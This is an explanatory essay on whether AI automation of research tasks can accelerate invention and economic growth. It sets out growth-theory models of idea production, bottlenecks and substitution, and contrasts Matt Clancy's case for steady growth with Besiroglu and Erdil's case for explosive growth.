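# Automating Invention: Can AI Speed Up Science and Technology if Parts of Research Stay Slow?

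## How economists describe invention and progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do many of the tasks in scientific research and invention, such as searching the literature, writing code, analysing data, proving theorems and proposing new molecules. Other parts of research still depend on slow experiments, on data that someone has to gather, and on people who check results and agree to act on them. Whether science and technology speed up in proportion to what AI can do depends on how these two kinds of work fit together. Economists studied a general form of this question long before current AI, in the theory of economic growth, the study of why output per person keeps rising over decades. Much of the debate about AI and invention uses terms from that theory.

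### Ideas and total factor productivity

*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) starts from the fact that US output per person has grown by around 2 percent a year for 150 years. At that rate, incomes double roughly every 35 years. More machines per worker cannot explain this on their own, because a worker's second computer adds less than the first. Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, explained growth mainly through ideas, meaning designs or sets of instructions. Any number of people can use the same idea at once without using it up, which is unusual for an economic good. Economists call such goods non-rival.

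One of Romer's favourite examples, which Charles Jones retells in *Paul Romer* (2019), is oral rehydration therapy, a cheap mixture of water, salts and sugar that keeps children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Once someone had discovered the right proportions, any number of parents could use the recipe without making it scarcer.

Because ideas are non-rival, a firm can double its output of an antibiotic by building a second laboratory with the same equipment and equally good chemists, without having to invent the antibiotic again. If the recipe also improves, output more than doubles. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas rather than on ideas per person. For example, the code for the first spreadsheet helped everyone who went on to use a spreadsheet, while an extra computer helps one worker.

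Economists can't count ideas directly, so they look for their effect on production. Their usual measure is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. TFP growth is output growth minus the growth of the inputs, each weighted by its share of costs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) that output in private business outside farming rose 2.6 percent in 2025. Capital input grew 2.7 percent and labour input 1.1 percent, for a weighted average of 1.7 percent. TFP grew 0.8 percent (the figures don't subtract exactly because of rounding), close to the average of 0.9 percent a year since 1987.

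TFP is a rough measure of invention. In its methods handbook, under *Office of Productivity and Technology*, the bureau lists economies of scale, better management and the movement of resources between uses as sources of TFP growth alongside technology. The yearly figures also vary widely. TFP grew 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025, but the pace of American invention probably didn't fall by nearly half in a year. A real change in that pace would probably take years to show up clearly in this series.

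### The idea production function

Growth economists link research to technology with an equation that they call the idea production function. In its simplest form it reads:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × research effort

Research effort is roughly the number of researchers, and research productivity is the progress achieved per unit of effort. If 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 2 percent a year, each contributes 0.002 percentage points. Doubling the number of researchers at the same productivity would raise growth to 4 percent. If productivity halved as the number of researchers doubled, growth would stay at 2 percent, so the growth rate alone would not reveal either change. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses this distinction to argue that research productivity has been falling.

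A second form of the equation says where research productivity comes from. Write A for the level of technology, R for research effort and c for a constant:

new technology per year = c × R × A^phi

Phi describes how existing knowledge affects the rate of new discovery. If phi is above zero, past discoveries help today's researchers, for example by giving them better instruments. If it is below zero, past discoveries make the next ones harder, perhaps because earlier researchers already made the easy ones. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, c × R × A^(phi − 1). When research effort is constant, growth is therefore steady if phi equals 1 and slows over time if phi is below 1.

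Suppose technology is at 100 and a fixed team adds 2 units a year, which is 2 percent growth. The table shows the same team once technology has reached 200.

| phi | Units added per year at 200 | Growth rate at 200 | Research effort needed to get back to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2% | the same |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.4% | 1.4 times |
| 0 | 2 | 1% | 2 times |
| −2 | 0.5 | 0.25% | 8 times |

With phi at 0.5, the team adds more each year, but growth still slows because the additions grow more slowly than the total. Charles Jones finds that data for the US economy as a whole are roughly consistent with a phi of −2, assuming that doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of ideas.

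If phi is below 1, steady growth needs ever more research effort. In the long run, technology grows at the growth rate of research effort divided by (1 − phi). With phi at −2, research effort that expands by 3 percent a year supports technological growth of 1 percent. If AI then doubles effective research effort once, growth doubles at first but drifts back to its old rate as problems get harder. Technology ends up permanently ahead of where it would have been, by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 26 percent. That is a large gain, but permanently doubling growth would require research effort to grow twice as fast permanently. Growth theorists are interested in AI because machines that do research can perhaps be multiplied at will, unlike human researchers.

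### Research as a chain of tasks

R in these equations combines all research effort, which is too coarse for analyzing a technology that is very good at some parts of research and useless at others. Economists therefore break research into tasks, the steps in making a discovery or invention. Benjamin Jones (2025), a different economist from Charles Jones, gives the design of a cancer drug as an example in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. Researchers first identify a mutation that drives the cancer. They then work in the laboratory, with instruments such as electron microscopes and mass spectrometers, to determine the structure and function of the protein involved, including how it changes chemically after the cell has made it. Next, they look for a compound that disrupts the cancer's pathway strongly enough and has few side effects. They test it in cells, then in animals,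 then in people.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, does one of these steps very well, but the trials in people still take as long as they did before.

Economists can choose how finely to divide research into tasks. In *What if we could automate invention?*, the economist Matt Clancy divides even a literature review into running searches, following citations, and scanning titles and abstracts. Finer divisions make it easier to see that automation usually happens a few tasks at a time. They also make it possible to define the automation share, the fraction of research tasks that machines do at a given time. To calculate a rate of progress from this share, Benjamin Jones's model needs two more quantities: how well the machines do their tasks, and how far doing more of one task can make up for doing too little of another.

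### Bottlenecks and substitution

A bottleneck is a task that limits the speed of a whole process because the process needs it and doing more of another task cannot replace it. For example, Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Economists measure how severe a bottleneck is with the elasticity of substitution, written sigma. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If data analysis becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to experiments and sigma is 0.5, a laboratory raises its ratio of analysis to experiments by only about 5 percent. Analysis then takes a smaller share of the budget, even though the laboratory does more of it.

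What sigma implies for progress is easiest to see with two equally important tasks, say analysis and experiments, each with an output of 1 at the start. Combined output is an average of the two:

combined output = [½ × analysis^r + ½ × experiments^r]^(1/r), where r = (sigma − 1)/sigma

Different values of sigma turn this formula into different familiar averages. With unlimited substitution it is the arithmetic mean, at sigma = 1 the geometric mean, and at sigma = ½ the harmonic mean. Benjamin Jones uses the comparison to show how much hangs on the choice. Here analysis improves without end while experiments stay at 1:

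| Output of analysis | Arithmetic mean (sigma infinite) | Geometric mean (sigma = 1) | Harmonic mean (sigma = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000,000 | about 500,000 | 1,000 | just under 2 |
| infinite | unbounded | unbounded | 2 |

An example explains the last column. A project with six months of analysis followed by six months of experiments takes a year. If the analysis becomes instantaneous, the project takes six months, so the laboratory finishes twice as many projects, and further improvements in analysis can't increase that number. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which describes how much a whole system gains when one component gets faster.

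A laboratory that no longer has to pay for analysis can spend the money on experiments, which the table does not account for. If analysis used to take half the budget and sigma is ½, Benjamin Jones's equations give a fourfold speed-up with this shift in spending, instead of the doubling. Moving people and money therefore raises the ceiling on the speed-up, but there is still a ceiling as long as sigma is below 1 and some tasks stay slow.

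When sigma is below 1, every task is essential. If any task is left undone, there is no output, and if any task is done only in a limited amount, output stays finite even with an infinite amount of everything else. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones) and *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) both describe this case in terms of "weak links". Aghion, Jones and Jones suggest that growth in the whole economy may be limited by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". How low sigma is in research is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement about AI is over the answer.

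### From research output to economic growth

Claims that AI "accelerates science" can refer to at least four different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

More research output means more papers, patents or candidate molecules. Their number can rise while the number of correct and useful findings stays the same. Faster discovery means researchers establish more new facts per year, as biologists did with protein structures once they had AlphaFold. Faster technology means the things people use improve more quickly, as when drugs cure more patients or solar cells turn more sunlight into power. Benjamin Jones treats AlphaFold as a case of a wide gap between discovery and technology, because a radical gain at one important task has not, by itself, made drug design as a whole much faster.

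Faster economic growth is even further off. Charles Jones, quoted in the Conversable Economist blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), notes that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. It is hard to think of a technology that has improved faster, yet US growth stayed near 2 percent throughout, partly because computing is only one of many inputs to the economy. Even if software became free, the economy would grow by a limited amount, because software makes up only about 2 percent of it.

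Benjamin Jones calls the general problem a "double bottleneck". Slow tasks hold back each line of research, and technologies that improve slowly hold back the economy, which combines them with all the others. Similarly, someone cured of cancer can still die of heart disease, so a large rise in lifespan requires progress against many diseases at once.

Conversable Economist raises the possibility that AI-based research will improve human well-being more by lengthening healthy lives than by increasing economic growth. If so, modest growth figures would understate what AI-assisted research had achieved.

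Three positions dominate the debate about AI and invention. Clancy, drawing on the model of Aghion and colleagues, argues that growth stays steady, though possibly at a higher rate than today, until machines can do every essential research task. Jones and Tonetti cite Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu, among others, for the more expansive view that AI could speed up progress many times over and even bring explosive growth, meaning economic growth at least ten times the past century's average for a decade or more. Other sceptics expect AI to multiply the number of papers without adding much progress.

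## The case that growth stays steady until invention is fully automated

Clancy makes the case for steady growth with a simple worked example in *What if we could automate invention?* He leads the Abundance and Growth Fund, a $120 million effort by the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving to speed up technological progress. He made up the numbers in his example to keep the sums easy.

### Human inventors and robot inventors

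Clancy measures technology on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can harness. A Type 1 civilisation harnesses all the starlight that reaches its planet, a Type 2 civilisation all the energy of its star, and a Type 3 civilisation all the energy of its galaxy. Each type uses about ten billion times as much energy as the one below it, so Clancy divides the gap between types into ten steps of 0.1, each a tenfold increase in energy use. Humanity is at about 0.7. Clancy measures the speed of progress by how long it takes to climb one step.

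Suppose people do all the inventing, everyone in the world works at it full time, the population grows by 0.7 percent a year, and each step takes twice as many inventor-years as the last. The population doubles in about a century. Twice as many inventors then face twice as much work, so civilisation climbs one step per century indefinitely. If the population grew by 1.4 percent a year, it would double every 50 years, and civilisation would climb two steps a century. If the population stopped growing, each step would take twice as long as the one before.

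If robots do all the inventing, a larger economy can have more inventors because it can build more robots. Birth rates, by contrast, no longer depend much on the size of the economy. Clancy assumes that each step up the scale allows ten times as many robots. The next step needs twice the work but has ten times as many robots to do it, so it takes a fifth of the time. If the step from 0.6 to 0.7 took 100 years, the next takes 20, the one after that takes 4, and the step to Type 1 takes less than a year. The remaining twenty steps, to a civilisation that spans the galaxy, take less than three months in total. All the steps after the first century take less than 25 years combined, however many there are.

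This acceleration depends on robots multiplying faster than invention gets harder. If each step allowed only four times as many robots, every step would still take half as long as the last. If each step allowed less than twice as many, progress would slow.

Clancy doesn't expect anyone to cross the galaxy in three months, because nothing travels faster than light. He uses the absurd result to show that however fast the robots improve everything else, settling the galaxy takes as long as its slowest part.

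### Partial automation

Neither scenario looks much like the present, in which machines do some research tasks and people do the rest. Clancy therefore adds a third scenario, in which machines take over 2.3 percent of the remaining human tasks every year. After a century, people do about 10 percent of the tasks they started with.

If every task has to get done, growth doesn't speed up as the robots' share rises, so the result isn't a blend of the other two scenarios. Clancy compares invention to a class project in which no one can leave until every student has finished. The robots finish their part sooner and sooner, but everyone still has to wait for the people.

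The speed of progress depends on the tasks that machines can't yet do. Each step up the scale needs twice as many inventor-hours on each of these tasks as the last step did, and only people can supply them. The supply for each task grows by 3 percent a year, with 0.7 percent coming from population growth and 2.3 percent from people moving over from newly automated tasks. At that rate it doubles in about 23 years, so civilisation climbs one step every 23 years, whether machines do 1 percent of the tasks or 99 percent.

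Growth does speed up at first, because the old pace was one step a century. If 3 percent growth in labour per task began at the start of a new step, that step would take about 56 years, and the next three would take 32, 27 and 25. After that, the pace settles at one step every 23 years. The table shows where it settles under other assumptions.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Population growth | Growth of labour per remaining task | Years per step |
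|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.7% | 0.7% | 100 |
| 2.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 23 |
| 2.3% | 0% | 2.3% | 30 |
| 2.3% | −1% | 1.3% | 53 |
| 4.6% | 0.7% | 5.3% | 13 |

The rows with a constant or shrinking population matter because many countries expect to be in that position. In the human-only scenario, progress fades once the number of inventors stops rising. With steady automation, progress continues as long as machines take over tasks faster than the population shrinks.

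### The model behind the example

Aghion, Jones and Jones replace research effort in the idea production function with a combination of many tasks, all of them essential (sigma is below 1). Machines do the automated tasks and researchers do the rest, with each group spread evenly over its tasks. As the economy grows, machines become plentiful, and the flow of ideas comes to depend on the researchers alone.

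Write theta for the rate of automation and n for the yearly growth in the number of researchers. After conversion to sigma, their formula for long-run growth is:

growth rate of technology = [theta / (1 − sigma) + n] / (1 − phi)

Without automation, theta is zero and the formula matches the one from the older theory. Automation adds a second source of growth in effective effort. Even if the number of researchers never changes, they work on fewer and fewer tasks, so there are more researchers per task.

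In Clancy's example, sigma is close to zero, so doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. The formula's numerator is then 2.3 + 0.7 = 3 percent. Each tenfold rise in energy use doubles the work needed for the next tenfold rise, which implies a phi of about 0.7 when energy is the measure of technology. Dividing 3 percent by 1 − phi, or 0.3, gives growth of 10 percent a year. That is a tenfold rise every 23 years, which matches Clancy's staircase.

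This makes his example the slowest case of the model. At a higher sigma of ½, the top of the formula becomes 2 × 2.3 + 0.7 = 5.3 percent, and a step takes 13 years instead of 23. Automating a task now both frees people for other work and leaves fewer slow tasks to hold down the combined output. Growth is faster but still steady.

The formula holds only if machines multiply faster than effective research labour does. Aghion and colleagues note that a phi above zero ensures this. If phi is far below zero, machines may multiply too slowly, and then a shortage of machines, rather than people, limits research.

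The same authors simulate an economy in which machines take over the production of goods in this gradual way. The automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent over several centuries, yet growth settles at a steady rate and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income. People do a vanishing fraction of the tasks, but those tasks are expensive and essential. This result requires that automation isn't too fast compared with investment. If automation is too fast, machine owners' share of income can rise towards 100 percent.

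### Why the rate of automation matters and the share doesn't

The growth formula includes the rate of automation but not the share of research already automated. This surprises most people, who expect faster progress when machines do 90 percent of research than when they do 10 percent.

If machines took over half of all research tasks and automation then stopped, the researchers who did those tasks would move to the other half, and progress would speed up. But this would be a one-off increase in research effort, and if phi is below 1, its effect on growth would fade. Machines would have to keep taking over tasks to keep growth high.

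Clancy thinks the computer age fits this description. Researchers began using word processors for typesetting, statistical packages for calculations and Google instead of searching the library stacks, while overall growth stayed steady or slowed. This history is consistent with his model but is fairly weak evidence for it, because growth would also have looked steady if computers had automated only a small part of what research needs.

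The case for steady growth depends heavily on the assumption that machines take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks. Going from 100 human tasks to 97.7 frees the same proportion of researchers as going from 10 to 9.77, even though machines take over ten times as many tasks in the first case. Suppose machines instead took over one of the original 100 tasks every year. Growth would then accelerate well before automation was complete, because labour per remaining task would grow by about 1 percent a year at first, 2 percent when half the tasks were left and 11 percent when ten were left. It would double when the number of tasks fell from two to one.

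So growth stays steady only if the number of tasks automated per year falls as full automation gets closer. That could well happen if the last tasks are the hardest. Clancy suspects that the last few percent will be more important and more difficult than people expect, so that full automation always seems to be just around the corner. But his model assumes this pattern, so it can't provide evidence for it. Jones and Tonetti use simulations to quantify several possible paths.

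Clancy grants that actual growth rates would fluctuate. Growth would be unusually fast in a year when machines took over an unusually large number of tasks. But he claims that growth can't accelerate *continuously* while people still do some of the essential tasks.

The automation share does matter at 100 percent. Once machines do everything, no human tasks hold research back, and growth no longer depends on the number of human researchers. Research effort then grows with the economy, as it did in the robot scenario. This can produce runaway growth, whereas automating almost all of invention still leads to steady growth in the long run.

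### What happens if some tasks aren't essential

Clancy acknowledges that the argument rests mainly on the assumption that every task is essential. In his example, robots can analyse data without help, but only people can run experiments. If scientists could make just as many discoveries with far fewer experiments and far more analysis, growth would accelerate much as it does under full automation, even though people still did some of the tasks. Clancy thinks a large subset of research tasks probably are bottlenecks. He doesn't try to measure how severe they are, and estimates of that come from other work.

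The mathematics shows how sharply the outcome changes with sigma. If sigma is exactly 1, Aghion and colleagues show that growth can explode while people still do many of the tasks. When technology raises output in proportion, their condition amounts to:

automation share in research > (1 − automation share in production) × (1 − phi)

If machines do half the tasks in producing goods and phi is ½, automating a little over a quarter of research tasks would be enough. If phi is −2, the right-hand side is 1.5, and no amount of automation in research alone would be enough. The published proof contained a mistake, which the economist Philip Trammell found and fixed.

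If sigma is above 1, researchers aren't a necessary input, and accumulating machines makes growth explode even without new automation. Aghion and colleagues treat this as a reason to focus on values below 1. History seems to support them, since two centuries of accumulating machines haven't produced an explosion.

Clancy's other simplifications matter less. He could replace the Kardashev scale with total factor productivity, add factories and offices to the economy, or let only some people be inventors, and the result would still hold. If he put a ceiling on technology, growth would follow the model until technology reached the ceiling, then stop. He adds that steady growth can hide a lot of upheaval in wages, employment and market power.

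### Whether full automation would be enough

Even when machines do all research, runaway growth requires a further condition. In Aghion and colleagues' model, the flow of new ideas then equals the number of machines times A^phi. Better technology makes the economy larger, and a larger economy builds more machines, so the number of machines rises with A. To a first approximation:

new technology per year = A^(1 + phi)

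If phi is above zero, the growth rate rises as technology improves, so fast that technology would become infinite on a particular date. Mathematicians call this a singularity. In the simplified equation, it arrives after 1/(phi × starting growth rate) years. If growth starts at 2 percent, that is 100 years with a phi of 0.5 and 500 years with a phi of 0.1. Nobody expects infinite output, so the date is best read as a sign that the model stops being usable sometime before then.

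If phi is below zero, growth slows down even though machines do all the research, because the easy discoveries are gone and the remaining ones are hard for machines too. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing, where AI might fix what is wrong with the fishermen but wouldn't change what is in the pond. Charles Jones's estimate of −2 for the US economy would imply this kind of slowdown. A negative phi slows growth less if machines also produce all the goods, because machines can then build more machines without waiting for workers. In that case growth keeps accelerating as long as technology keeps improving at a steady rate.

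Physical limits could also hold growth back. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit their efficiency. If physical tasks are essential, output would still depend on how fast they improve, even if a superintelligent system made every thinking task infinitely productive. An explosion in intelligence would lead to an explosion in output only if intelligence could speed up physical technology without limit, and Aghion and colleagues leave open whether it could.

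They also describe how partial automation might *reduce* growth. Suppose every innovation has a step that machines can do and a step that needs human researchers. If the machines become very fast, each new product soon loses its market to the next one. Companies then earn little from paying people to do the human step, and innovation could taper off. This effect depends on how firms compete and profit from inventions, which governments can influence, so it is less fixed than the limits set by thermodynamics.

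### Clancy's practical obstacles

In June 2023 the magazine *Asterisk* published *The Great Inflection?*, a written debate between Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu about AI that can do most or all of the tasks people do. Besiroglu, then a research scientist at MIT and associate director of the research group Epoch, argued that such AI would probably bring explosive growth.

In a version of Clancy's model that fits the twentieth century more closely, machines take over 1 percent of research tasks each year, which frees 1 percent of the workforce for the remaining tasks. Every task also takes 1 percent more hours each year, because innovation gets harder. These effects cancel out, so the economy keeps growing at 2 percent. Growth would explode only if machines took over tasks much faster or took over all of them.

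But the debate assumed AI that *could* do most or all human tasks, which seems to meet the exception in Clancy's own model. Clancy answered that AI could be capable of a task without having taken it over. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow automation, and listed many examples.

Much research happens in the physical world, and robots good enough to do it may arrive later than expected. Many jobs have never produced data that a machine could learn from, so an AI with a robot body might have to learn at the speed of a human apprentice. Research also alternates between thinking and testing. A medical researcher has to wait for a disease to progress, a social scientist for a policy to take effect, and a rocket engineer for someone to build and launch the rocket. New drugs need clinical trials before regulators approve them.

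Other obstacles would slow the economy even if research sped up. Crops take time to grow, some raw materials are scarce, and people have only so many hours a day for entertainment. Audiences pay for live concerts although recordings are better and cheaper, and voters may insist on human politicians and judges. Builders need planning permission, while doctors, lawyers and plumbers need licences. Some uses of intelligence cancel each other out, as when rival advertisers or both sides of a patent dispute get better AI.

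Clancy didn't think any one of these obstacles would prevent explosive growth on its own, but he expected different ones to matter in different industries and to add up. Some industries would have no serious obstacles and might improve explosively, but their products would become cheap and make up little of the economy unless demand for them rose just as dramatically. Besiroglu replied that a vastly larger research effort would get around many of the obstacles, for example by running experiments in parallel. Clancy considered that possible but speculative.

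The list is plausible, but Clancy didn't estimate how many years each obstacle would add or how much of the economy it would affect. A reader who thinks determined effort would overcome most of them within a few years can accept his whole model and still expect very fast growth.

### How likely Clancy thinks explosive growth is

Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10 to 20 percent, given the kind of AI the debate assumed, and thought that such growth would most likely be near the low end of what counts as explosive. Besiroglu put the chance at 65 percent. If growth were 20 percent a year, a decade would bring about as much progress as 90 years at the usual 2 percent. Clancy noted that people once went from covered wagons to rockets in 90 years.

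He also distrusted economic models when they were applied so far outside the conditions they were built for. He thought they correctly predicted that AI would raise growth, but couldn't reliably predict by how much. This doubt applies to his own model too. It's a reason to avoid probabilities near 0 or 100 percent, but it doesn't favour steady growth in particular.

Clancy gave the same estimate of 10 to 20 percent in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that produces a podcast. He said he would find even 5 percent growth a year remarkable. This time he supposed that invention consists of 1,000 tasks that can partly substitute for each other, and considered what would happen if AI did far more of the tasks it was good at. If having a thousand times as many digital researchers let people do their own tasks a tenth as thoroughly, inventions would come ten times as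 fast. But he objected that growth didn't noticeably jump as computers improved, so calculation must be a poor substitute for the other tasks.

He also considered a sudden surge in which machines took over 90 percent of the human tasks. There would then be ten times as many people for each remaining task, though they would need retraining, and a scientist doesn't easily become an entrepreneur. The effect could be larger if sigma is above zero. With sigma at ½ and unlimited machines, Aghion and colleagues' equations give a hundredfold rise in effective research. Growth could therefore be steady in the long run even if a very large burst comes first.

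However, a single burst of growth would fade quickly. Suppose growth in technology jumped from 2 to 20 percent a year and automation then stopped, with the number of researchers constant. Growth would fall to 10 percent after ten years if phi is ½, and in less than two years if phi is −2. To stay explosive for a full decade, growth would need a larger initial jump or further waves of automation.

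In the interview, Clancy also pointed out that if 100 billion digital scientists handed over the blueprints for the next 50 years of technology, the situation would be roughly the one many countries are already in. Those countries use technology about 50 years behind that of the United States. They can copy the designs, buy advanced chips from existing factories and borrow the money. Even so, the best performers have grown by about 10 percent a year. Countries that reach 20 percent are nearly always small ones that have just found natural resources.

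This is probably his best evidence against growth of 20 percent a year, since it involves real economies with access to far better technology. But it shows how fast people adopt inventions, and doesn't show that discovery would stay slow. Poorer countries also lacked a large supply of AI workers who could help them adopt the technology.

People who expect explosive growth often note that the Industrial Revolution raised growth about tenfold. Clancy found in estimates for 1200 to 1600 that growth matched the later industrial rate about a third of the time, sometimes even when averaged over 30 years. Wars, plagues or other setbacks presumably reversed those gains. The Industrial Revolution thus made permanent a growth rate that economies had often reached before, whereas no economy has sustained growth of 20 percent a year through better technology.

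Clancy named two things that would make him take explosive growth more seriously. One was rapid adoption of AI across many industries. The other was scientific teams shrinking after decades of growth, which would suggest that researchers were using AI for work that co-authors used to do. Language models had already made him less sure of his view. He had once written literature reviews full-time, and he thought machines might soon be able to do that job.

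He also found it very plausible that machines would eventually do nearly everything. But if that took a long time, people would be rich by then and might spend their money on things that machines can't supply, such as the company of other people. The economy might then not grow explosively even after full automation, because people wouldn't want ten times as much of what machines make.

### What a small boost is worth

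Someone who expects steady growth can still think AI is extremely valuable. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, published in April 2026 in his newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, Clancy estimated what it would be worth if US output per person grew by 2.1 percent instead of 2 percent for one year, a 5 percent increase in the pace of progress, and then returned to 2 percent. He made no new forecast about explosive growth in the article.

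Output per person is about $90,000, so an extra 0.1 percent is $90. The gain lasts beyond the first year, because later technology builds on a slightly higher base. Clancy assumed that the average American, who is about 40, would receive the $90 every year until retiring at 65. For 340 million people over 25 years, that comes to $765 billion.

Clancy then added the value of better health. American life expectancy has risen by about 0.1 years per year for several decades. If medical progress also ran 5 percent faster for one year, people would gain an extra 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. The US health department values a year of life at between $282,000 and $1.5 million. Clancy used the lowest figure, which makes the 1.8 days worth $1,410 per person and $479 billion in total. The income and health gains together come to about $1.2 trillion. With the department's highest figure, the health gain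 alone would be worth about $2.5 trillion.

The calculation leaves out people not yet born and treats a dollar in 25 years as equal to a dollar today. Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026) provides a fuller model, which follows the economy for 300 years with and without the boost. It calculates how much cash, paid out today, would make people as well off without the boost as with it. With Clancy's default settings, the result is again $1.2 trillion. By the simpler calculation, a single year of growth at 3 percent instead of 2, with health improving in proportion, would be worth about $12 trillion.

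## The case that AI will speed up progress many times over

People who expect AI to speed up progress many times over mostly use the same growth theory as Clancy. They agree with him that ideas get harder to find and that slow tasks can hold back fast ones. But they expect AI to leave fewer tasks to people, and for less time. They also think a huge supply of cheap AI workers could achieve a great deal even while some tasks stay slow.

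### The feedback argument

A larger economy can support more researchers. Their ideas raise output, which can support still more researchers. In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu interprets much of human history this way. When most people lived close to subsistence, better farming fed more people, some of whom found ways to improve it further. On this view, which the economist Michael Kremer popularized, population and output both grew faster and faster for thousands of years.

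The loop weakened around 1900, when people in richer countries began having fewer children, so rising output no longer led to more people. Besiroglu thinks this is why electricity and computers didn't push growth above its usual 2 percent. Neither could fully replace a human worker, so the supply of workers and researchers still depended on birth rates. AI that could do a researcher's whole job would restore the loop, because rising output could pay for more computers to run it.

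The loop doesn't have to speed up, because each new idea may be harder to find than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, work out when it does. They assume that machines do all the work in both factories and laboratories, and that fixed shares of output go to new machines and to research.

Write d for the returns to scale in production. This is the percentage by which output rises when every input that money can buy rises by 1 percent and technology stays the same. If a company can copy a factory and everything in it, d is 1. If the copy has to share land or energy that nobody can expand, d is lower. Assuming that doubling research effort doubles the flow of ideas, growth accelerates if:

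d + 1/(1 − phi) > 1

The second term is the long-run percentage gain in technology from 1 percent more research effort. With phi at −2 it is a third.

Suppose d is 1 and the number of machines doubles. Output doubles too, and the extra research makes technology about 26 percent better. Each machine now produces 26 percent more, so spending the same share of output on new machines makes their number grow 26 percent faster. If the first doubling took 20 years, the second takes about 16, the third about 13, and the tenth two and a half. If d were only 0.5, output per machine would fall by about 11 percent with every doubling, and each doubling would take longer than the last.

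Erdil and Besiroglu use Bloom and colleagues' estimates to put the second term at 0.32, so d has to be above 0.68. They think d is well above that in today's economy. This requirement is much weaker than the one for runaway growth when machines do only the research, which is that phi be above zero.

In their literature review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek find the same difference between automating production and automating research. Fully automating production would raise growth dramatically in all the main models. Automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone. So the most robust version of the case depends on AI that can run factories and build robots, not just do research.

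Land or energy could still run short and pull d down. Erdil and Besiroglu note that people have built on only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and that sunlight could supply about a thousand times as much energy as people use. So even if output needed land in strict proportion, it could grow more than fiftyfold before land ran out. At 30 percent growth a year, that would take about 16 years, which is long enough to count as explosive growth, though clearly a short burst.

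### Growth from cheap digital workers alone

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that explosive growth doesn't require new ideas if digital workers are cheap enough. They hold technology constant and let the economy invest in AI workers and ordinary capital. Their threshold for explosive growth is 30 percent a year, higher than the 20 percent used in the debate with Clancy.

The result depends mainly on the cost of building a digital worker. At 2023 chip prices, enough computing power to match a middle estimate for the human brain cost about $15,000 per worker. At that cost, if people save 20 percent of output, growth is about 30 percent a year. If the brain does ten times as much computing, which is within the range of estimates, each worker costs $150,000 and the same equations give only 6 percent. But computing prices were halving roughly every two and a half years, so a tenfold difference in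 cost would disappear in a little over eight years.

These figures leave out depreciation. If chips and other machines lost 30 percent of their value each year, the economy would have to save 40 percent of output to grow by 30 percent. Some East Asian countries have saved that much, but Western countries haven't. The calculation also assumes software as efficient as the brain and leaves out the cost of robot bodies. Industrial robots cost around $100,000 each.

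An economy could grow in this way while science continued at its old pace. Erdil and Besiroglu think there is plenty of demand for more of what already exists, because raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times without new technology. That is a reasonable point about economic growth, but it is not evidence that invention would speed up.

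### When people still do some of the tasks

Besiroglu also had an answer to Clancy's argument, which is about the period before machines can do everything. He estimated, conservatively in his view, that if AI could do 75 percent of all tasks, having ten times as many digital workers would raise output about as much as doubling all human inputs. A human workforce can't grow tenfold in a few years, but digital workers run on chips, and companies can make more chips.

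Whether ten times as many digital workers is a conservative figure depends on sigma. If sigma is ½, the averaging formula implies that three times as many would be enough to double output. If sigma is ⅓, even an unlimited number would only just double it, unless the people they replaced moved to the remaining tasks.

That movement of people makes a large difference. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how far output rises when machines do their tasks in practically unlimited amounts and everyone else concentrates on the rest. With their symbols converted to sigma, the formula is:

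rise in output = (1 / share of tasks left to people)^(1 / (1 − sigma))

| Tasks left to people | Sigma near 0 | Sigma = ⅓ | Sigma = ½ | Sigma = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times | 128 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times | about 3,200 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 89 times | 400 times | about 36,000 times |

This is the reasoning behind Besiroglu's claim that a few bottlenecks aren't enough to block explosive growth. He thought Clancy would need to show that AI can't do roughly a quarter or more of all tasks. Even if AI couldn't do a quarter of them, he expected output to rise tenfold to a hundredfold.

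Growth from a rise of that size is temporary, and its annual rate depends on how long the rise takes. An eightfold rise means 23 percent growth a year if it takes ten years, but only about 4 percent if it takes 50. Besiroglu therefore argued that Clancy's argument also required automation to take roughly a century. He expected computing power to go from enough to automate 20 percent of tasks to enough for 90 percent within a few decades. With sigma at ½, going from 20 to 90 percent multiplies output by 64. That is about 15 percent growth a year over 30 years and 23 percent over 20, so on his timetable this effect might fall slightly short of explosive growth.

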